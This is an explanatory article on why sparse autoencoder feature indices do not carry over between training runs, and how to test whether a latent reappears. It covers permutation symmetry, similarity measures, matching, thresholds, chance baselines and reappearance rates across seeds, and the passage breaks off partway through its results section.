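# Reproducing interpretability results that name sparse autoencoder features: why feature indices do not carry over, and what to publish instead

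## What a feature index identifies, and what counts as reproducing a result

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to break that activity into parts people can understand. When a language model processes text, each layer produces a list of numbers, called the activation vector and written h, for every token (a word or piece of a word). Each number is the output of one neuron and often has no single clear meaning. For example, *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A common explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more properties in a layer than the layer has neurons by assigning each property its own direction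 in the space of activations. Researchers use SAEs to try to recover those directions.

An SAE has two halves. The encoder turns h into a list z, usually much longer than h, in which nearly all entries are zero for any given token. The decoder then adds up a few fixed vectors, weighted by the nonzero entries of z, to get an approximation ĥ of the original activation. In the notation of Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*:

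z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

W_enc and W_dec are matrices of learned weights, b_enc and b_dec are learned offsets, and σ is a function that leaves most entries at zero. The simplest σ is ReLU, which replaces negative values by zero. TopK keeps only the k largest entries, and JumpReLU keeps an entry only if it exceeds a learned threshold of its own. Training looks for weights that make the following loss small, averaged over many activations:

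‖h − ĥ‖² + α · L_reg(z)

The left-hand term is the squared reconstruction error. L_reg penalises activity in z, typically by summing its entries, and the coefficient α sets how much that penalty counts. (A TopK SAE can do without the penalty, since k already fixes the number of active entries.)

A latent is one learned unit of an SAE. The latent with feature index i consists of row i of W_enc and entry i of b_enc, which determine when it is active, and column i of W_dec, which is the vector it adds to the reconstruction. The full set of decoder vectors is the SAE's dictionary, and the number of latents is the SAE's width. The researcher chooses the width. Bricken and colleagues, for example, fitted SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents to the same 512-neuron layer.

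Strictly, "feature index" is a misnomer, because the index identifies a latent. In *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) reserve "feature" for a property of the model's representations or behaviour, which a latent may or may not capture. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, because the method has yet to establish that latents match the model's features. Much of the literature uses "feature" for both, which is where the term "feature index" comes from.

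Papers often identify a latent by its number and a short description. *Distribution-Aware Feature Selection for SAEs* (2025) lists latent 8168 as "legal evidence in judicial contexts", latent 8195 as the name "Robert" and latent 5340 as spinal injuries. Suppose, similarly, that a team trains an SAE with 16,384 latents on the activations after layer 12 of a language model and reports that latent 4,217 detects legal citations. The latent is active on most tokens inside strings such as "347 U.S. 483" and on almost nothing else, and setting it to zero makes the model worse at completing citations. If all of this is true, what has the team told a reader who wants to check it?

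### Why the order of latents is arbitrary

The training loss does not depend on the order of the latents. For example, consider a toy SAE with three latents that reads activations of length two and has a b_dec of zero. Its input is the activation h = (3, 4), from a token inside a court citation that contains a year. Each latent's activity is the inner product of its encoder row with h, plus its offset, with negative results set to zero.

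| Latent | Encoder row | Offset | Decoder vector | Activity on h | Index before shuffle | Index after shuffle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French text | (1, 0) | −3 | (1, 0) | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Dates | (0, 1) | −3 | (0, 1) | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Legal citations | (0.6, 0.8) | −1 | (0.6, 0.8) | 4 | 3 | 1 |

Before the shuffle z = (0, 1, 4), and the decoder returns

0·(1, 0) + 1·(0, 1) + 4·(0.6, 0.8) = (2.4, 4.2).

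Now move the encoder rows, their offsets and the decoder columns together into the new order. The code becomes z = (4, 0, 1), and the decoder returns

4·(0.6, 0.8) + 0·(1, 0) + 1·(0, 1) = (2.4, 4.2).

The reconstruction is the same, so the squared error is still 0.4, and the entries of z still sum to 5, so the penalty is the same too. Training therefore doesn't favor either arrangement. Yet every index now refers to a different feature, and a reader who looks up "latent 3, legal citations" in the shuffled SAE finds dates. The encoder and decoder must be shuffled in the same way. If only the encoder is shuffled, the output becomes (4.6, 0.8), a poor reconstruction of (3, 4).

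In general, reordering an SAE's latents doesn't change its output. Suppose we replace W_enc by P W_enc, b_enc by P b_enc and W_dec by W_dec Pᵀ, where P is a permutation matrix. If σ treats all entries alike, the new code is Pz, and W_dec Pᵀ P z = W_dec z because Pᵀ undoes P. This also holds for TopK, except when there are ties, because it selects entries by size and not by position. For JumpReLU, the thresholds must be reordered with the rows. Three latents can be arranged in six ways, while the number of arrangements for the invented SAE's 16,384 latents has more than 60,000 digits.

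Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, use a copy of an SAE with its features shuffled to explain why two SAEs can't be compared index by index. They also note that in ReLU networks, a unit's input can be multiplied by a positive factor and its output divided by the same factor without changing the function. Standard SAE training removes this freedom to rescale by holding every decoder vector at length one, but no comparable convention fixes the order of the features.

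Some SAE designs do give meaning to a latent's position. Matryoshka SAEs, which Shi and colleagues review, train nested prefixes of the dictionary so that each prefix has to reconstruct the activation alone. Early latents therefore have a different role from late ones, though latents can still swap positions within a block. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) proves that the order is unique under ideal conditions, where the data are exact sparse combinations of a suitable dictionary, the coefficients are nonnegative, and the latents are ordered by how often they are used. Real activations may not meet these conditions. Outside such designs, even optimistic theory does not determine the order, and the recovery result in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) holds only up to a reordering of the dictionary and a choice of signs.

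Retraining an SAE usually changes some of its latents as well as their order. A translation table, made by pairing the latents of the two SAEs by similarity (this is called matching), would therefore solve only part of the problem. Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs on the same activations in the same order and changed only the seed, the number that fixes the random starting weights. Latent 1817 in one SAE is active on adverbs of frequency such as "often", and its counterpart in the other is latent 66, with a similarity of 0.97, where 1 means identical directions. A translation table handles that case, but not latent 12314, which is active on the abbreviated country name in United States Supreme Court citations, much like the invented latent 4,217. Matching paired it with latent 6024, which is active on characters embedded in longer words, at a similarity of only 0.10. By Paulo and Belrose's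 criterion, only 42% of the latents in this pair of SAEs had a proper counterpart.

### Two kinds of checkpoint, and what else stands behind the number

A checkpoint is a saved set of weights, and work on SAEs involves checkpoints of at least two networks, the SAE and the language model. *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026) uses "SAE checkpoints" for the published weights of Gemma Scope, a collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 language models whose latents the website Neuronpedia documents by number. Suvorikova and colleagues mention comparisons across "model checkpoints", meaning checkpoints of the language model. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) discusses noise between checkpoints saved successively while training an SAE. A sentence like "the latent changed between checkpoints" could therefore mean that someone trained the SAE for longer or fine-tuned the language model. Using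 the full terms "SAE checkpoint" and "model checkpoint" avoids this ambiguity.

Checkpoints from the same SAE training run are not interchangeable either. During training, Bricken and colleagues periodically reset the encoder weights of latents that had stopped activating, to fit data that the SAE was reconstructing badly. An index therefore refers to a new latent after a reset.

If a reader has the SAE checkpoint, its weights determine which latent has index 4,217. The other items below matter because they affected those weights or determine the encoder's input.

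| The index depends on | Consequence for "latent 4,217" |
|---|---|
| SAE weights | Any other saved file, even from the same run, may hold a different latent at this position. |
| Language-model weights | A changed model feeds different activations to the encoder, so the same latent may be active on different text. |
| Layer or site | An SAE for layer 13 has its own latent 4,217, with no necessary relation to the one for layer 12. |
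| Width | Another width means another training run. The main SAE of Bricken and colleagues has 4,096 latents and so no latent 4,217 at all. |
| Training text | Text that lacks legal citations gives the SAE nothing from which to learn a latent for them. |
| Seed | New starting weights change the order and part of the contents. |
| Architecture and training settings | A different σ, sparsity level or length of training leads to different weights. |

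An SAE's training base consists of the model checkpoint, the layer or site, and the training text. If two properties always occur together in the text, reconstruction alone cannot reliably separate them, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) points out. For example, an SAE whose training text contains citations only inside court opinions might well learn a latent for court opinions rather than one for citations.

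Layers need particular care because using an SAE on the wrong layer may not cause an error. In many language models, the activations passed from one layer to the next all have the same length, so an SAE fitted to layer 12 will accept input from layer 13 and return plausible-looking numbers. Gemma Scope contains more than 400 SAEs by Shi and colleagues' count, covering three sites in every layer of two Gemma 2 models and selected layers of a third, so "latent 4,217 in Gemma Scope" could refer to any of several hundred units.

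Sharing a seed can also make SAEs look more alike than they would if trained independently. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every SAE in Gemma Scope started from the same seed. They suspect this helped an earlier study align latents between adjacent layers. Similar latents in two SAEs from the same release are therefore weak evidence that a run with a different seed would produce them again.

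### Re-running, re-deriving and extending

"We reproduced the result" can describe three quite different achievements, and the invented finding comes out differently under each.

Re-running means repeating the computation on the same SAE checkpoint. A second team downloads the SAE, feeds it the same activations and checks that latent 4,217 is active where the original team reported. The team can also try new court opinions, which tests the description harder but still tests the same latent. *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery* (2026) reports a large internal re-run of 1,080 saved checkpoints from 540 SAE training runs. With all model and dataset revisions pinned, it recomputed both the selection of latents and their detection scores. A successful re-run rules out many bugs and transcription errors, but it doesn't show whether another training run would have produced a citation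 latent.

Re-deriving a result means training a new SAE on the same language model and finding the phenomenon again. In the new SAE, latent 4,217 might be active on closing brackets in program code, while citations might activate latent 11,902, be divided between a latent for federal courts and another for state courts, or have no latent of their own. Failing to find citations at the old index would therefore not be evidence against the finding. The second team needs a selection procedure, which is a fully specified rule for picking latents from any SAE, and an evaluation metric, which is a measurement that the chosen latent must pass on passages not used to select it. A simple selection procedure would score every latent by how well its activity separates 500 passages with citations from 500 without, and pick the one with the highest score. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* similarly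 recommends that benchmarks replace random samples of latents with reproducible selections that transfer across training runs.

Whether the latent found this way is "the same" as the old one depends on the criterion used. Suvorikova and colleagues prove that two latents can have identical decoder vectors and never be active together, and that two others can have perfectly proportional activity and decoder vectors at right angles, even when both SAEs reconstruct their input exactly. Some claims don't require the latents to be the same. For example, if the claim is that the model's activations contain a direction that detects citations, a new latent that passes the evaluation metric supports it whether or not that latent resembles latent 4,217.

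Extending a result means showing that the finding holds in another language model, which may be a fine-tuned version of the original or an unrelated system. Finding the same result in many SAEs trained on one model is not evidence of this. *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery* counts its SAE seeds as repeated measurements, "not additional independently trained models".

The bare index serves only one of these three aims, re-running, and only for a reader who already knows which SAE checkpoint, model checkpoint and site it belongs to. For re-deriving, the old index can at most help the reader find an example of what to look for.

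The same goes for extending a result. Bricken and colleagues write their indices in the form A/1/3450, for language model A, dictionary run 1, latent 3450. That latent is active on Arabic script. To see whether it would appear in another model, they trained language model B, which differed from A only in its random seed, and fitted an SAE to B using activations from different tokens. They then searched the new SAE for the latent whose activity correlated most strongly with that of A/1/3450 over about 41 million tokens. The best match was B/1/1334, with a correlation of 0.91, and it is also active on Arabic script. Looking up latent 3450 in the new SAE would have been pointless. If the search had found nothing, the cause could have been model B or the SAE fitted to it, since both were new. Re-deriving the result on the original model first would help distinguish these explanations.

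## Testing whether a latent reappears in another autoencoder

The match between A/1/3450 and B/1/1334, the two latents for Arabic script, rests on a correlation of 0.91 between their activities. Whether 0.91 is enough depends on what the number compares, how many candidates the search covered and what score unrelated latents would reach. A full test of whether a latent reappears has five steps:

1. Choose a measure of similarity between latents.
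2. Match the latents of the two SAEs by that measure.
3. Set the threshold above which a match counts as a reappearance.
4. Compare the result with what chance would produce.
5. Report how uncertain the result is.

The first three are best fixed before looking at any results, because each can change the answer a great deal. Suvorikova and colleagues scored the same five small SAEs in several ways. With a threshold of 0.7, they found a counterpart for about 1% of latents by one measure and about 30% by another.

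### Three measures of similarity

Take latent i in one SAE and latent j in another, both fitted to the same site of the same language model. Let d_i and d_j be their decoder vectors, scaled to length one, let z_i and z_j be their activities, and let E stand for the average over the tokens of some chosen text. In this notation, the three measures that Suvorikova and colleagues compare are:

Decoder similarity: s_dec(i, j) = d_i · d_j

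Activation similarity: ρ_act(i, j) = E[z_i z_j] / √(E[z_i²] E[z_j²])

Causal similarity: s_caus(i, j) = E[e_i · e_j] / √(E‖e_i‖² E‖e_j‖²), where e_i = F(h − z_i d_i) − F(h)

F is the rest of the language model, from the SAE's site to an output such as the next-token scores. So e_i is the change in that output from removing latent i's contribution to the activation h. All three measures are cosines, and 1 means full agreement.

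Decoder similarity requires only the two sets of weights, so it takes the least computation and is the most common choice. It is meaningless between sites with different activation spaces, such as those of two different language models. Activation similarity still works there if both models read the same tokens, but its value depends on the text. Causal similarity also requires running the rest of the model with each latent removed.

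Suvorikova and colleagues use two constructions to prove that decoder vectors and activity can disagree even when reconstruction is exact. In the first, all activations lie along a single direction g, so h = s·g for some positive strength s. One latent handles weak activations, with s up to 2, and another handles strong ones. Both have decoder vector g, and each has activity s within its own range and zero outside it. Exactly one of them is active on any token, so the reconstruction is perfect. If a second SAE has the same two latents, the latent for weak activations in one SAE and the latent for strong activations in the other have a decoder similarity of 1 and an activation similarity of 0.

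The second construction uses activations of the form h = s·(g₁ + g₂), where g₁ and g₂ are orthogonal. Two latents both have activity s, and one adds s·g₁ while the other adds s·g₂. The reconstruction is again exact, but activation similarity is 1 and decoder similarity is 0. Low reconstruction error therefore doesn't justify substituting one measure for the other. A realistic example of the first construction could be two citation latents that add the same vector, one active only in court opinions and the other only in newspapers.

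*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) compared SAEs with 768 and 1,536 latents on GPT-2, a small language model from OpenAI. Among pairs with a decoder similarity above 0.5, decoder similarity closely tracked similarity of activity, with a coefficient of determination of 0.87. That supports using decoder similarity, which takes less compute, as a substitute for comparing activity in close matches, but it gives little evidence about pairs below 0.5. The five SAEs with the 1% and 30% results had 64 latents each and came from a tiny model trained on children's stories. Their average latent's closest counterpart had a decoder similarity of 0.435, so the GPT-2 result mostly doesn't cover them. A high decoder similarity therefore usually comes with similar activity, but two latents with a low one may still be active on much the same text.

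A decoder comparison can also produce false positives. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes latents whose decoder vectors point in the right direction but which are almost never active, because TopK keeps selecting other latents. Measuring a latent's activity on ordinary text would reveal this.

Causal similarity combines the other two in a simple way if F is close to linear. Let J be the matrix that describes how small changes in the activation change the output. If J is the same for all inputs, then to first order

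s_caus(i, j) = ρ_act(i, j) · cos(J d_i, J d_j).

Latents that are rarely active together therefore cannot have a high causal similarity. The second factor can also contradict the decoder similarity. Suppose d_i and d_j are proportional to u + 0.2v and u − 0.2v, where u and v are orthogonal unit vectors. Their decoder similarity is 0.92, but if the later layers respond only to v, the two latents push the output in exactly opposite directions. A decoder match is thus not enough to support a claim about how a latent affects the model's behaviour.

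### Matching the latents

With a measure chosen, the next task is to pair the latents. Suppose two SAEs have three latents each and these decoder similarities:

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| A2 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.15 |
| A3 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.40 |

Nearest-neighbour matching pairs each latent in autoencoder A with the most similar latent in autoencoder B. A1 and A2 both match B1, with similarities of 0.95 and 0.80, and A3 matches B3 with a similarity of 0.40. B2 has no match, although it is quite similar to A2.

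One-to-one matching rules out such sharing. Of the six ways to pair three latents with three, it picks the one with the largest total similarity. Here that is A1 with B1, A2 with B2 and A3 with B3, for a total of 0.95 + 0.75 + 0.40 = 2.10. Trying every pairing would be infeasible for thousands of latents, but the Hungarian algorithm finds the best one without doing so. Its running time still grows with the cube of the width. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, needed a few hours on a multi-core processor to match one pair of SAEs with 65,536 latents.

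With a threshold of 0.7, either method finds counterparts for two of A's three latents. At 0.78, nearest-neighbour matching would still find two, but Hungarian matching would find only one. In trained SAEs, the choice of method seems to matter little at 0.7. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the intersection of the sets of latents matched by the two methods was 97.8% of the size of their union. Paulo and Belrose also found that the Hungarian algorithm paired most latents with their nearest neighbours.

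Someone looking for a single published latent can take its nearest neighbour without matching the other 16,383. For comparing whole dictionaries, one-to-one matching is more suitable because it prevents one latent in B from being the counterpart of many latents in A. However, when the SAEs have equal width, it assigns every latent a partner, even if the latent has no real counterpart. This is how a citation latent was paired with one for embedded characters, at a similarity of 0.10. A partner therefore counts as a match only if its similarity passes a threshold.

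### Thresholds, shared latents and average scores

A cosine of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 46 degrees, which may seem generous. Paulo and Belrose settled on it after they saw that the similarities of matched latents formed two groups, one high and one low. Their examples give some idea of what lies on each side. At 0.75, latent 14931 and its partner 5456 are both active on percent signs. At 0.44, latent 5888 is active on abbreviations in legal citations and its partner 6649 on punctuation. (They picked these pairs as illustrations, favouring low-similarity pairs whose second latent had a poor explanation, so the examples can't establish where the line belongs.)

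Their full rule for a shared latent is stricter than a single cosine threshold. They run the Hungarian algorithm once on the decoder vectors and once on the encoder rows. A latent is shared if both matchings give it the same partner and both cosines are at least 0.7, and otherwise it is an orphan. In the example above, A2 would be an orphan if the encoder matching paired it with B3, even though its decoder similarity with B2 is 0.75. The encoder check matters because the encoder decides when a latent is active, but the check still compares weights, not activity on text.

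*Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) also filters out latents that collapsed during training, keeping only those whose encoder row and decoder vector have a cosine above 0.1. Because such a filter changes the denominator, researchers who report "60% shared" need to state whether they mean 60% of all latents or 60% of those that pass the filter.

A single threshold also doesn't show how close the latents below it came to matching. *PhysSAE* (2026), a study of SAEs on networks that solve differential equations, reports the share of matched latents above 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, along with the mean and median similarity. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) objects to single thresholds for a related task, counting near-duplicates within one dictionary, and repeats the count at 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. Near-duplicates are worth counting before any cross-seed comparison, because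 several can have the same nearest neighbour in the other dictionary, but one-to-one matching can pair only one of them with it.

Two common scores avoid a threshold by averaging. Mean maximum cosine similarity (MMCS) averages each latent's similarity with its nearest neighbour:

MMCS(A → B) = (1/n) Σ_i max_j (d_i · d_j)

For the three-latent example, the mean best similarity from A to B is (0.95 + 0.80 + 0.40)/3 = 0.72. The score depends on the search direction. From B to A, the best similarities are 0.95, 0.75 and 0.40, with a mean of 0.70.

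The other score, from Song and colleagues, is the pairwise dictionary mean correlation coefficient (PW-MCC). It averages over the best one-to-one matching M:

PW-MCC(A, B) = (1/n) max_M Σ_(i,j)∈M |d_i · d_j| / (‖d_i‖ ‖d_j‖)

The example gives 2.10/3 = 0.70. With more than two SAEs, Song and colleagues average the score over all pairs. They take absolute values, as is standard in the older literature on recovering hidden sources from mixed signals, so that a flipped sign doesn't count as a difference. This is debatable for SAEs because their activities are never negative, so a latent with decoder vector −d always pushes the activation the opposite way from one with d. Anyone looking for a particular latent should check the sign of the match.

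Neither average describes an individual latent. A PW-MCC of 0.70 could come from a dictionary in which every latent has a cosine similarity of 0.70 with its partner, or from one in which 70% match perfectly and the rest have a similarity of 0. A low score also doesn't necessarily mean that the latents are wrong. In a synthetic test with twice as many latents as true features, Song and colleagues found that single SAEs recovered the true features well, scoring 0.95 on the same scale. Agreement between SAEs was only 0.77 because different runs had learned different latents from among several good candidates.

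### Split latents and optimal transport

A threshold on pairs works badly when one latent in the first SAE corresponds to several in the second. Suppose the first SAE has a latent for legal citations with activity z. In the second SAE, several latents divide its occasions among themselves, one for federal courts, one for state courts and so on. Each part has activity z on its own share of the tokens and zero elsewhere. If part k accounts for a share q_k of the original's energy, meaning its mean squared activity, then E[z z_k] = E[z_k²] = q_k E[z²], and therefore

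ρ_act = q_k E[z²] / √(E[z²] · q_k E[z²]) = √q_k.

If a latent splits evenly in two, each part has a similarity of √0.5 = 0.71 to the original, barely above the usual threshold of 0.7. With three parts the similarity is 0.58, and with four it is 0.50. A latent split in four would therefore count as missing, although the four parts together reproduce its activity exactly. Decoder similarity instead overstates the match. In this idealised model, which Suvorikova and colleagues use, all parts keep the original decoder vector, so each of four parts would have a decoder similarity of 1 and count as a full counterpart, even though it covers only a quarter of the citations.

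Optimal transport allows a latent to have several partial counterparts. The name comes from the problem of shipping goods from suppliers to customers at the lowest total cost. In the version of Suvorikova and colleagues, latent i of the first SAE supplies a_i, its share of that SAE's total energy, and latent j of the second receives b_j, defined in the same way. Shipping from i to j costs c_ij = 2(1 − ρ_act(i, j)) per unit. A transport plan P is a table of nonnegative amounts whose rows sum to the a_i and whose columns sum to the b_j. They choose the plan that minimises

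Σ_ij c_ij P_ij + ε · KL(P ‖ a ⊗ b).

The KL term measures how far the plan is from spreading each latent's supply over all receivers in proportion to their size. A larger ε produces a more diffuse plan. The fraction P_ij/a_i is the share of latent i that the plan assigns to latent j. For the latent split in four, considered in isolation, the plan assigns 25% to each part, which accounts for the whole latent.

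The fractions can also show that one latent matches another more fully than the reverse. In the children's-story SAEs, latent 21 of one seed and latent 13 of another are both most active on "mom", "dad" and "my". On stories about families, the plan assigned 98.75% of latent 21 to latent 13, but that amount made up only 54.76% of latent 13. So latent 21 is contained in latent 13 rather than equal to it. A single similarity score can't show this because it is the same in both directions.

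The main cross-seed experiment tested whether SAEs with different seeds disagree more on some text than on other text. For the five SAEs of 64 latents, with ε set to 0.30, the mean transport cost was 1.028 on stories about animals and 1.054 on stories about families. The difference was small, but the cost was higher on families for all ten pairs of SAEs, and for all 190 pairs when Suvorikova and colleagues raised the number of seeds to 20. The result did not generalise when they trained SAEs with 3,072 latents on GPT-2 small, Pythia-160M and a larger story model, using ten seeds for each. The confidence interval for the difference included zero in all three models.

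The SAEs disagreed disproportionately about low-energy latents. Across those three models and two widths, the latents holding about half of the energy accounted for only 16–29% of the transport cost, while those holding the last tenth accounted for 28–40%. A citation latent that is inactive on most text would probably be in this low-energy group, for which a good overall score is least informative.

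The fractions from optimal transport are harder to interpret because they depend on ε. Comparing an SAE with itself is a useful check, since each latent should go entirely to its own copy. With ε at 0.10, the plans kept 99.8% of the mass on these identical pairs for the small SAEs, about 80% for GPT-2, and only 28–29% for Pythia-160M. A fraction of 30% would therefore be a weak match for the small SAEs but about as much as an exact copy receives for Pythia-160M. Anyone publishing transported fractions should also publish ε and the self-comparison.

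### What chance would produce

The cosine between two random directions in n dimensions is usually close to zero, with a standard deviation of 1/√n. But a nearest-neighbour search takes the largest of many cosines, and this maximum grows with the number of candidates. It averages about 0.14 for 16,384 random directions in 768 dimensions, the size of a typical GPT-2 SAE, and about 0.29 for 64 directions in 64 dimensions. The 0.435 for the children's-story SAEs is therefore only one and a half times what random dictionaries would give. A single match at 0.7 in a large SAE is far higher than random directions would produce.

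Two papers at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning use this kind of baseline to study how long an SAE has to train before its dictionary is reproducible. In *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Liu derives the expected maximum from extreme-value theory, the mathematics of the largest values in a sample. The predictions came within 0.03% of measured baselines for 128 to 1,024 dimensions. Liu then trained SAEs with different seeds on a small transformer that does arithmetic modulo 113. Reconstruction error stopped improving by epoch 20 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), when the MMCS between seeds was still no better than random. The MMCS then rose for more than 1,000 epochs and levelled off at 0.73, 2.44 times the random score.

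On the language model Pythia-410M, Liu's SAEs of various widths all reached 4.3 to 4.7 times the random score once they had trained long enough. These multiples can't be compared directly with 2.44, because the random score is much lower in 1,024 dimensions than in 128. For a few thousand latents it is a little over 0.1, so the actual cosines would be roughly 0.5. Readers therefore need both the raw similarity and the multiple of chance.

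*Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* reports the same lag. With limited training, reconstruction could appear to have converged while decoder similarity was still within 1.5% of the random baseline. Longer training raised decoder similarity, but agreement in activity and in function improved more slowly. (*Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* has an almost identical abstract and is best treated as the same study.) If a latent fails to reappear, the first explanation to rule out is that one of the SAEs stopped training too early. A flat reconstruction curve is not enough to rule this out.

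High scores can also be misleading. When Liu's training procedure reset inactive latents, the MMCS jumped to 0.888 at epoch 10 but later fell below that of SAEs trained without resets. The jump plausibly occurred because both runs reset their latents towards the same badly reconstructed inputs, which would make the vectors similar before either SAE had learned much.

Each measure needs its own baseline. Hungarian matching scores lower than nearest-neighbour matching on random dictionaries, because it can use each latent only once. Activation similarity has a baseline well above zero for latents that are active often. For example, two unrelated latents that are each active on a quarter of tokens, always at the same strength, have a ρ_act of 0.25. In the children's-story SAEs, 16 of the 64 latents are active on each token, so some of their high activation similarity comes from this baseline.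 Ordinary correlation removes this effect by subtracting the means. Using it lowered the average similarity after Hungarian matching from 0.57 to 0.48.

Random directions are also an easy baseline to beat. SAEs trained on the same activations concentrate their latents in the directions where those activations vary, so their vectors will resemble each other more than random directions do, even if no latent in one SAE has a true counterpart in the other.

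### How sure one can be after a few reruns

Uncertainty comes from the text used for the comparison and from which SAEs happened to be trained. To estimate the uncertainty from text, Suvorikova and colleagues resample whole documents, because neighbouring tokens are not independent, and recompute the entire comparison each time. This works poorly for rare material. In a synthetic test where one document in 200 was of an influential type, nominal 95% intervals from samples of 64 documents contained the true value only 27.5% of the time, because most samples had no document of that type. A comparison of citation latents on general web text could have the same problem, and text chosen to contain many citations would help.

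Variation between SAEs is often larger than variation between documents. In the five-seed comparison of animal and family stories, the standard error due to seeds was 0.0038, against 0.0018 for documents. Five SAEs form ten pairs, but the pairs are not independent because each SAE appears in four of them. Suvorikova and colleagues allow for this by leaving out one seed at a time and measuring how much the result changes.

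For an individual latent, the most direct statistic is the reappearance probability of Gerasimov and colleagues. They choose one SAE as the anchor and train N more on the same data with the same settings and new seeds. For latent i of the anchor, they count the number X_i of new SAEs that contain at least one latent with a decoder similarity of 0.7 or more. The estimate is

p̂_i = X_i / N.

Since the seeds are independent, X_i follows a binomial distribution with N trials. Gerasimov and colleagues call a latent stable if p̂_i is at least 0.95 and unstable if it is at most 0.05. Their main experiment had 95 reruns, and few other teams could run that many.

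With few reruns the estimate is much weaker than it looks. Suppose a team retrains its SAE four times and the citation latent reappears every time, so that p̂ = 1. If the true probability is p, four out of four happens with probability p⁴. This equals 0.05 when p = 0.47. The one-sided 95% lower bound is therefore only 0.47, and a latent that reappears in half of all runs remains quite compatible with the result. The same calculation for other numbers of reruns gives:

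| Reruns, all with a reappearance | One-sided 95% lower bound on p |
|---|---|
| 4 | 0.47 |
| 9 | 0.72 |
| 19 | 0.85 |
| 59 | 0.95 |
| 95 | 0.97 |

A single miss costs a lot at this scale. Three reappearances in four reruns give a lower bound of about 0.25.

These bounds hold only if the team chose the latent before the reruns. If every latent in an SAE of 16,384 had a reappearance probability of one half, about 1,024 would reappear in all four reruns by chance. A team that picks its latent from those that reappeared every time should train more SAEs and count reappearances only in the new ones.

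## How many latents survive a change of seed, data or width

Few teams can train 59 more SAEs to check whether one latent reappears. Published experiments on whole dictionaries give a rough idea of what to expect, but their main results range from 30% of latents surviving to an average similarity of 0.97. Much of that variation comes from what the researchers changed, which model they studied and how they defined survival.

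### Changing only the seed

Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs that differed only in seed and found counterparts for 42% of the latents. Each SAE had 32,768 latents and was trained on the output of the sixth MLP in Pythia-160M over 8 billion tokens. (An MLP is the part of a layer that processes each token separately.) On Meta's Llama 3 8B, which has about 50 times as many parameters, the share was only 30% for SAEs with 131,000 latents.

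The 42% appears in both the January 2025 preprint by Paulo and Belrose and the version for the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations, but a blog post by EleutherAI, their research group, gives 53% for what looks like the same pair. The model, layer, width, text and threshold are the same, as are the average similarities of 0.72 for latents whose encoder and decoder matchings agree and 0.33 for the others. The paper also requires the two matchings to agree on the partner, but this can't account for the difference of 11 percentage points. According to EleutherAI, the 0.7 threshold already excludes over 99% of the latents on which the matchings disagree, so the extra condition could remove at most one point.

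Paulo and Belrose don't mention the earlier figure, and the reason for the change is unknown. One possible reason is a looser threshold. For its plots, EleutherAI averaged the encoder and decoder cosines, and more latents have an average of at least 0.7 than have both cosines that high. The 42% is the better figure to cite because it passed peer review and comes with code and SAE checkpoints.

Paulo and Belrose trained seven more SAEs with new seeds, matched all 36 pairs among the nine, and counted the latents that had no counterpart in any other SAE. The share fell from 58% in the original pair to about 35% with nine SAEs. If every latent had the same 42% chance of reappearing in each other SAE, only 0.58⁸, or 1.3%, would have no counterpart in any of the other eight. Latents must therefore differ greatly in how likely they are to reappear, and some seem to have almost no chance. A curve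 that levels off above zero also fitted the decline significantly better than one that falls to zero, although nine SAEs are few to extrapolate from.

In these experiments, overlap fell as the SAEs became wider and as k, the number of active latents, increased, but rose with longer training. It was roughly constant across the middle layers of Pythia and lower in the earliest layers and the last. On GPT-2, SAEs trained with a penalty on activity overlapped more than TopK SAEs did. This helps to reconcile the results with *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* and another earlier study, in which more than 90% of the latents in narrower ReLU SAEs on GPT-2 had counterparts across seeds.

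Many orphans have clear interpretations. Paulo and Belrose gave a language model 40 examples of text for each latent and had it write an explanation. The model then used the explanation to predict which of 200 new passages activated the latent, and half of them did. The share of correct predictions is the latent's detection score, which averaged 0.72.

Latents with counterparts in more SAEs tended to have higher detection scores, but many orphans scored well too. Latent 12314, the Supreme Court citation latent without a real counterpart, scored 0.865. Latent 21463, which is active on definite articles and other words common in legal documents, scored 0.91, although its similarity to its partner was 0.27. A team could publish a citation latent with a convincing explanation and a high detection score, but a second team could train another SAE on the same data and find no latent with similar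 weights.

### Which latents come back

The nine-seed experiment suggests a split between latents that usually return and those that hardly ever do. Gerasimov and colleagues measured this split directly with their 96 TopK SAEs, each with 16,384 latents and a k of 64. The SAEs read GPT-2's residual stream (the running total to which every layer adds its output) after layer 7. The average reappearance probability was about 0.75. Many latents reappeared in nearly every run, a smaller group in almost none, and relatively few were in between.

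In their comparison of SAE types, about 52% of the latents in such SAEs were stable (reappearing in at least 95% of runs) and about 10% were unstable (at most 5%). A second table for what appears to be the same setting gives 45% and 8%, with no explanation for the difference. As Gerasimov and colleagues increased training from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the unstable share fell, then levelled off at about 8%.

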